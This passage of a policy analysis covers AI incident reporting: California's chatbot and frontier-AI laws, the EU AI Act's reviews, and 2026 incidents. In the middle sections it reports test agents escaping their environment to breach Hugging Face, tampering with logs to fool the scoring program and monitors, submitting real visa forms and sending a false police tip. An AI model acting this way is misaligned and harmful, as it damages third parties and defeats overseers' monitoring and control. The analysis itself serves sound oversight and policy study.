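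Character.AI took two steps that SB 243 did not require, before the law took effect. On 29 October 2025, 16 days after the governor signed the bill, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). It also introduced age checks. The lawsuits and the FTC's questions probably influenced the company at least as much as the law did. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages, had left in place the design features that foster dependence, and had not addressed how suddenly losing a chatbot they relied on would affect young users.

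The company's legal problems continued after the restrictions. Kentucky sued it in January 2026, in the first such case by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, and in the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs as well as possible litigation liabilities and its dealings with regulators. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to the court's approval, and that under-18s' accounts and data would not be transferred. Excluding the data protects children's privacy,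 but it could make it harder for a later investigator to study the conversations that led to the law.

### What later evidence supports

Evidence about harm is still limited. Common Sense Media found in July 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly. These figures show how many teenagers use the technology, not how many it has harmed. In a four-week trial the same year, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 adults who used ChatGPT. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause, and the trial did not include children.

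The required safeguards may also be insufficient. In 2025, RAND researchers asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The answers generally matched clinicians' judgement for the least and most dangerous questions but were inconsistent for those in between. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times. If that is accurate, a protocol that only refers users to crisis services would not have prevented his death. By June 2026, families across the country had filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases over chatbots, according to MLex. Without findings on what went wrong in each case, nobody can confidently apply the recurrence test to SB 243.

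Requiring a crisis protocol was still sensible, because it costs little and responds to a specific omission. Dropping the audits and the fuller counts was the larger loss, and legislators could have kept both without slowing the bill.

Padilla's SB 300, which would widen SB 243's clause on sexual content, was in its current form by 5 January 2026, four days after SB 243 took effect. The state Senate had passed it 38–0 by the time the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it for a July hearing in *Companion chatbots* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September the governor signed further child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions. At least six other states now restrict how chatbots interact with minors. In April, a US Senate committee unanimously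 approved a bill to bar children from companion chatbots, though its members expected it to be hard to pass.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns that conflicting rules could burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose, who writes for a technology-policy think tank, favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms rather than bans and age verification. SB 243 is fairly close to that approach.

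Virginia's legislature chose to study chatbot regulation first, sending two bills to its technology commission in 2026. The commission's report, *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), suggests regulating design features more than content, requiring disclosures that build up evidence, and reviewing the effects of any law after it passes. SB 243 has no expiry date or required review.

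## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and California's reporting law

Two weeks before he signed the chatbot law, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings 37 days after discovering that its models were responsible, a quarter of the time US regulators took to publish their full report on the Flash Crash. But California officials said that SB 53 had not required the company to report the breach.

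### From the first warning to the reports

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own report, as relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents going online when they are not allowed to | About 6 weeks before |
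| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 11 before |
| 8 July | The main attack begins | 0 |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a breach | 8 |
| 19 July | Another OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert | 11 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 13 |
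| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical account | 21 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 49 |

Hugging Face discovered the breach within eight days, and OpenAI took 12 days to discover its own part in it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

As with the 737 MAX, people who could have acted had seen signs of the danger earlier. If the alert of 27 June counts as discovery, OpenAI detected the problem 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The company's monitoring was inadequate in other ways, but in this case it worked. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the agents, and staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. In its report, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Better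 monitoring alone would not have prevented the decision to continue, which may have looked reasonable in June, when the activity had not yet reached Hugging Face.

Like Uber after the Tempe crash, OpenAI changed its practices before publishing its findings. A representative told California legislators on 10 August that the company had halted the tests and redesigned its testing environment, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

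OpenAI's quick disclosure also helped other companies. Anthropic searched the logs of about 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. It announced them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement. Meta disclosed a similar incident around the same time. Anthropic's policy manager told legislators that the company had searched its logs because of the Hugging Face incident, so the three cases might have gone undetected for much longer without OpenAI's announcement.

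### What the outside investigators did not examine

OpenAI (2026) said on 29 July that it was working with METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved. METR and Redwood's report was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's was 37. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including their written reasoning, and arranged for them to talk with staff. METR called this an excellent precedent for independent investigation.

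However, OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine. Forlini reports that the company asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warnings in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them.

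The outside report could therefore describe the agents' actions but not judge the company's. It leaves open whether staff had good reason to let the June test continue, who else knew about the alert, and whether the fixes are likely to work. OpenAI's own report covers more of the timeline, but on those questions the company is assessing itself. The company's report also omits the instructions researchers gave the agents. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the outside researchers' work but said it barely touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures".

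METR says that a fuller investigation would require investigators to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. Even several months would be fast compared with the NTSB's work on the Tempe crash. But the NTSB can ask why managers ignored a warning without the company's permission. No US body can yet do the same for AI, although the pending review-board bills might create one.

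Some state officials can compel evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week of the reports. Both are looking for possible violations of the law, so they may never publish what other developers most need to know.

### What SB 53 requires

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the law the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

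Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

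The public cannot obtain the individual reports, because the law exempts them from California's public-records act. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor that combines the details and omits the companies' names. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid, but a developer might not learn from a rival's failure unless the rival chooses to publish it, as OpenAI did in July.

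If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after its discovery on 20 July. The breach became public on the second day of that period.

### Why the breach fell below the threshold

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He did not go through the law's definition, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

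| Incident that a developer must report | What happened in July | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this causes death or injury | No reported injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | An attack without human direction, but no reported harm on the required scale | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
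| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents altered records of their own actions | Arguable |

The catastrophic-risk category includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if there is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Stolen data could count because the law defines property to include intangible things, but nobody has suggested that Hugging Face's losses came close to $1 billion. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, that would not qualify under this category either.

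Deception is the only category that does not require harm, so it is the closest to covering near misses. METR and Redwood found that the agents put a lot of effort into tampering with logs of their own activity, mainly to fool the program that scored the test. Lawyers would have to decide whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI about its controls or monitoring. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out, but this was a test of hacking. Cal OES would still have to find that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

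Snow spoke 16 days before the METR report came out. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, summarised the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage, and omitted deception. Officials had good grounds to rule out the other three categories, but the public record does not show how they ruled out deception.

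The harm requirements were late additions to the bill. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The July version of the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. A California Assembly analysis that September recorded that amendments had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

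There are reasons for a high reporting threshold, but they do not justify leaving out an event in which AI agents broke into another company. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to capture every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. If companies had to report every odd action by a model in testing, the few serious cases could be hard to find. NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order partly to reduce work on minor crashes. However, only a few developers train models of this size, so Cal OES could probably handle many more reports.

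Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the law left "gaping holes". She asked Snow whether anyone had filed a report through the portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number. She thought OpenAI's voluntary report would probably be more useful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53.

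### Attempts to widen the law

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update certain definitions to keep up with the technology. When critics complained about the law's limits, the governor's office and Snow pointed to its capacity to evolve. But the yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and not the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that mattered in July.

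The review could also extend the reporting duty to less powerful models. Anthropic's representative told legislators that one of the models in its three July disclosures was not a frontier model, and asked whether the computing threshold was too high. A model below the threshold that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage as a frontier model would, but its developer has no duty to report the break-in, however serious.

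On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would extend the requirement to some near misses.

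The emphasis on unreleased models matters less than it seems. Under SB 53, developers are already asked to say whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and the law's definition of an incident doesn't require the model to have been released. The July breach fell outside that definition because of the harm requirements, not because the models were unreleased. OpenAI's wording would remove those requirements for break-ins, but it would not cover an agent that causes trouble without breaching anyone's security.

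Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have acted earlier. His previous bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of the leading developers and a way to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Neither can show that audits would have changed the decision OpenAI's staff made on 27 June. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that regulation works better at the federal level.

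The legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request and five days after its report (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, 2026). That left almost no time to amend SB 53. In October, legislators questioned AI executives and experts at another committee hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

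On 7 December, 103 days after OpenAI's report, lawmakers introduced a new package of bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists the package's aims as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. These are much more ambitious than a wider reporting duty, which even OpenAI supports, and will probably be harder to pass.

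New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act of 2025 built on SB 53, and the Illinois law of 2026 was the first in the country to require outside safety audits, according to Senator Wiener's office. Such audits were one of the main provisions California lost when its governor vetoed SB 1047. An audit required by law would not depend on a company's goodwill, unlike METR's access to OpenAI. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures does a different job from an investigator who reconstructs a failure.

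### Anthropic's October disclosures and the false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by models it had been testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

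The August visa applications came after Anthropic had published its July review, but that review covered cybersecurity tests and would probably not have detected a model that was filling in forms. It is debatable whether the applications were a recurrence of the July failures. Submitting a visa form has little in common technically with breaking into a server, but in both cases a model that was supposed to stay in a test environment acted on a real system.

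Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police received the tip the day it was sent but could not have known that a model in a test had written it, so detection time runs until Anthropic's discovery.

The account does not give exact dates, but detection took at least 52 days, if the model sent the tip on 31 July and Anthropic found it on 21 September, and at most 91, if those dates were 1 July and 30 September. For example, if the model sent the tip on 15 July, Anthropic found it on 25 September, and the police heard on 3 October, detection would have taken 72 days and notification eight.

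The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. A rule requiring developers to notify victims within a day would have cut seven of the 80 days. Almost all of the delay came before Anthropic knew, and legal deadlines such as SB 53's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. A strict deadline could discourage a company from looking for incidents. Shortening detection time requires a duty to monitor, as OpenAI proposed, or a duty to search old logs after another company reports a failure, as Anthropic did voluntarily in July.

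### The federal response

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's October disclosures within days. It said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. Companies did not yet have an agreed way to report incidents. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for receiving the reports.

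The day after that meeting, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Less than three months had passed since OpenAI's announcement. Like the first circuit breakers after the Flash Crash, the practices needed no new statute, but the circuit breakers were binding.

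The practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits or security measures its operator has set to confine the task or keep humans in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider caused the behaviour, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a web page. A "control near miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

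These definitions cover far more than SB 53 does. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would both appear to be control incidents. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack began, would probably be one too. If OpenAI had reported that access within 15 days, the agencies could have known about the problem well before Hugging Face was harmed, though they might still have done nothing, as OpenAI's own staff did in June.

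The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Developers can share what they learn about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. The visa and police cases suggest why near misses are worth collecting. Each did little damage but revealed a weakness that could have done more in another setting.

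Hoefer supports this kind of reporting but warns that a candid report could also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. This problem is worse for a voluntary scheme, because a company worried about liability can say less. Researchers at GovAI, a think tank, have also recommended that reporting schemes cover near misses and encourage candid early reports.

### The Carnegie study

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study published on 10 November 2026, considers how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Under SB 53, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The state can then use this information to write better rules.

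According to the study, some decisions that seem administrative are important because early choices will affect how California manages risks for years. Officials must decide which companies the law covers, how detailed those companies' published frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. The sorting method matters most for speed. OpenAI's June alert reached people who could act on it, but they misjudged it. A state office with less technical knowledge could easily make the same mistake with a developer's report.

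Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a critical first step but not a final one. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the study's contributors now works at Cal OES, and another, who helped lead the working group that first proposed this approach, now works at Anthropic. Their agreement that the state needs more information about incidents is more persuasive because they have little reason to exaggerate the law's weaknesses.

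The events of 2026 support them on this point. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from the companies involved and from researchers OpenAI invited in, and none of it came from a report that SB 53 required. Companies may be less forthcoming about a failure that is more embarrassing or easier to hide. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident that May in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it either.

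## The EU AI Act and laws that schedule their own review

The European Union's AI Act schedules much more review than SB 53, whose yearly review covers only three definitions. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, must check every year whether to change the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029. Without waiting for that evaluation, the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

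### The record of scheduled reviews

An ex post review is an evaluation of a law already in force, to see whether it works and whether it should change. Legislators can let the government decide whether to hold one, or they can write a review clause into the law, which sets a date by which someone must report.

In *Simpler, more streamlined and smarter regulations are required* (2025), which announced that year's *Regulatory Policy Outlook*, the OECD urged governments to renew their efforts to review regulation. According to the OECD's *Ex post evaluation*, only 7 of 38 member countries require periodic evaluation of all primary laws (those passed by a legislature). Another 4 require it for all major primary laws and 13 for some, while 14 have no requirement. The OECD scores countries from 0 to 4 on how well they evaluate primary laws, and the average rose from 0.89 in 2014 to only 1.34 in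 2024.

The EU scores better than most countries, but its reviews usually come late. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), the European Court of Auditors examined reviews that four Commission departments carried out between 2013 and 2016. Of 85 reviews, 69 missed their deadline. The average delay was just over a year, and more than 16 months for full evaluations. The Commission rarely explained the delays to legislators, although national governments caused some of them by applying the law or sending in their data late.

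Of 88 reviews that the auditors assessed, 79 stated clear outcomes or next steps. But Parliament had reacted to only 17 of 77 reports within six months, and the Council, which represents national governments, to 27. A stated next step may also never happen. The Commission evaluated REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, in 2018 and promised a revision for 2022, but the revision stalled, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Delayed REACH revision holding back promise of Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability*.

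One of the auditors' examples concerns car emissions. In November 2013 a Commission review acknowledged that the official test might not represent real driving, so that cars could pollute more than the limits allowed. The Commission's impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions regulation, published two months later, did not take this finding into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests broke in September 2015, 22 months after the review. The review had identified a weakness in the test but had not discovered the cheating.

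Since 2008, British governments have promised to send Parliament a memorandum on most new Acts three to five years after royal assent. A select committee then decides whether to investigate further. The Lords review of the Inquiries Act 2005 was one such review, though it came nine years after the Act. In 2024–25, departments made 77 submissions to the independent committee that checks the evidence behind regulations, according to its annual report, RPC (2025). Seventy were impact assessments, so at most seven were reviews of regulations already in force.

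In the United States, the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 gives agencies ten years to review any rule that significantly affects many small businesses. An agency can meet this duty by deciding to leave the rule unchanged. Ten years may suit a rule on food labels but may be too long for one on AI. When the EU signed the AI Act, ChatGPT had existed for less than two years.

### What companies must report

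The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. As under SB 53, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider generally has 15 days to report, but 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and tell the Commission immediately.

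The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is broader than California's. It includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar threshold, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that illegally rejected women would qualify. DLA Piper also reports industry complaints that many of the terms are vague. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission invited comments on a draft until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

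Only providers of high-risk systems have to file these reports, so the reports can show that an existing rule is failing but are much less likely to reveal a dangerous use that is missing from the high-risk list. Evidence of such uses has to come from complaints, researchers, journalists or the makers of the underlying models.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate reporting duty. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage candour. A voluntary code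 of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Regulators can also learn from "sandboxes", in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before release. The authorities that run them must report each year on incidents and lessons learned and, where relevant, suggest revisions to the Act. Sandboxes are one of the few parts of the Act through which officials could learn from a problem before it hurts a customer. But the Omnibus gave countries an extra year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes, and the first report is due a year after a sandbox opens.

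### From one incident to an amended list

The Commission can change Annex III by delegated act. It may add a use if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. Among other factors, it must consider whether such systems have already caused harm, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities.

Suppose an AI tutor, a use that Annex III does not mention, gives dangerous advice to schoolchildren. Education is one of the annex's eight areas, so the Commission could add tutors to the list. The table shows how long each step would take, from filing the report to amending the annex. The law sets the times for reporting and for objections, and the 12-month wait comes from the yearly assessment. The other times are rough estimates.

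| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports the incident | 2 days | 15 days |
| National authority informs the Commission | Same day | 1 month |
| Commission takes up the question | At once | 12 months, at the next yearly assessment |
| Commission drafts the change and consults | 4 months | 18 months |
| Parliament and Council may object | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | About 7 months | Just over 3 years |

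Parliament and the Council can shorten the last step by telling the Commission early that they will not object. Seven months would still be longer than the 35 days US regulators took to approve circuit breakers after the Flash Crash, but shorter than most of the other cases took. In the meantime, authorities can order a company to fix or withdraw a particular system. Companies would probably also get time to prepare before the new entry applied to them.

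The first step may not happen, because AI tutors are not yet on the list and their makers therefore have no duty to report under Article 73. The Commission might have to learn of the problem from the news.

A companion chatbot does not fit easily into any of the eight areas, and the Commission cannot add a ninth unless Parliament and the Council pass a law. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must consider whether to propose new areas. If chatbots caused a new kind of harm in September 2028, the next scheduled review would be due in August 2032. With the average delay the auditors found, the review would appear around December 2033. If legislators then took as long as they did over the original Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, they would adopt the change in early 2037, more than eight years after the harm.

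That is close to a worst case, because the Commission can propose a law at any time. It proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (European Commission, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025), and the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law 231 days later.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the Omnibus the first formal set of amendments to the Act and the postponement of those rules its most consequential change.

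| Provision | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | In effect in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | On paper |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for generators already on sale | Yes |
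| Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Not yet required |
| Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Rules for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The duty to report incidents took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. On a plain reading, no provider has to file an Article 73 report before December 2027.

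Some systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules start unless its design later changes significantly. Most AI products change often, which may limit the effect of this exemption. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and the authorities themselves must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change. An automated benefits system like Robodebt, introduced today, could run for more than three and a half years before the high-risk rules applied to it.

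The reasons for the delay were mostly administrative. According to the EU's regulation, the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Applying the rules anyway would have raised companies' costs sharply, and companies would have struggled to prove that they met unfinished standards. The EU has at least set fixed dates. If the new date for the Annex III rules holds, they will start to apply 1,267 days after the Act was signed.

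The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Once incident reporting starts in practice, providers of high-risk systems in these groups will report to the AI Office instead of the authorities of up to 27 countries. This should make it easier to notice when the same fault occurs in different countries, such as Spain and Finland. The AI Office can also inspect premises and order companies to keep their data, powers that many investigators in earlier cases would have wanted.

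A less noticeable change may have the opposite effect. The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for providers' plans for monitoring their systems after release. It will now publish guidance with a voluntary template, due in September 2027. The EU says this lets companies fit monitoring to their own organisation, but regulators may find it harder to compare data across companies.

The EU made these changes without evidence of how the high-risk rules work, since those rules had never applied. Its evidence on other recent packages is also in doubt. Regelrådet (2026), Sweden's regulatory scrutiny body, reported on a study of omnibus packages that changed more than 50 EU laws and found that the Commission had published no impact assessments with them. It recommended a follow-up of each package as soon as legislators adopt it. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, objects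 in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) that the Commission wants to define more fully when "urgency" can justify skipping such assessments. The OECD's *Way forward towards efficient and effective regulatory simplification* is more sympathetic to cutting rules, but also argues that the results will last only if governments invest in ex post evaluation.

### Whether a review or a report has changed a rule

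The new ban on making intimate images without consent comes closest. The EU's explanation of the ban refers to the Commission's duty to keep the list of banned practices under review and to the widespread use of "nudification" tools since the Act's adoption, but it does not cite the findings of any review. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. Legislators added it after that winter's Grok controversy, which had also prompted Britain to act. Public events therefore probably did more than the review schedule to bring about the ban.

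The stated reasons for the ban and the rest of the Omnibus include no incident reports made under the Act. Reports on high-risk systems could not have contributed, because no one had to file them yet.

The ban applied from 2 December 2026, 147 days after the signing of the Omnibus and about ten months after the British offence took effect. Unlike that offence, the EU ban also covers the company that supplies the tool. A company may not sell a system that is meant to produce such images. It also may not sell one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable safeguards in place. Filtering and training a model to refuse are examples in the law, which does not require any particular method, so it should stay useful as image generators change.

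### Calendars and events

The best argument for scheduled reviews is that they don't depend on someone being hurt first. The Commission's reviewers noticed the weakness in the emissions test without a scandal to prompt them. A date in a statute also gives legislators a deadline to enforce. The European Parliament's research service keeps a running list of the reviews the Commission must carry out, according to EP Think Tank's *Scrutiny Toolbox*, so a missed deadline is at least visible. Australia's government, by contrast, has no deadline for deciding on a law for automated decisions.

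The argument against scheduled reviews is that their dates are set in advance, whatever happens in the meantime. The Omnibus made this worse for the AI Act by postponing the high-risk rules but leaving the review dates in Article 112 unchanged. When the Commission reports on Annex III's areas and the system of supervision in August 2028, the rules for listed uses will have applied for eight months, and those for products will start that same day. The first sandbox reports may arrive just as the Commission finishes. By the full evaluation in August 2029, officials will have 20 months of experience with listed uses and 12 with products.

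Under the Commission's own guidance, an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data. The high-risk rules will not have that much until December 2030 at the earliest. The Commission could report on time in 2029 with little evidence, or wait for the evidence and report late, as it usually has. The next full evaluation is due in 2033.

The yearly assessment of the two lists is better suited to AI, because it is frequent and does not require a judgement on the whole law. Two assessments were due by December 2026. But the Act only requires the Commission to assess whether the lists need changing and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The duty lasts as long as the Commission's delegated power, which runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

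Research on older technologies suggests that regulators have learned more from incidents than from scheduled reviews. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) reviewed the history of regulation for cars, aviation and other complex technologies and found that rules tended to develop from what people learned after accidents. One of its examples is American car safety policy, which until the 1960s concentrated on preventing collisions through better roads, driver education and traffic laws. As deaths approached 50,000 a year, regulators accepted that some crashes would always happen and began to require manufacturers to protect the people inside the car. An evaluation of the existing traffic laws might have found them reasonably effective and missed the need for this protection.

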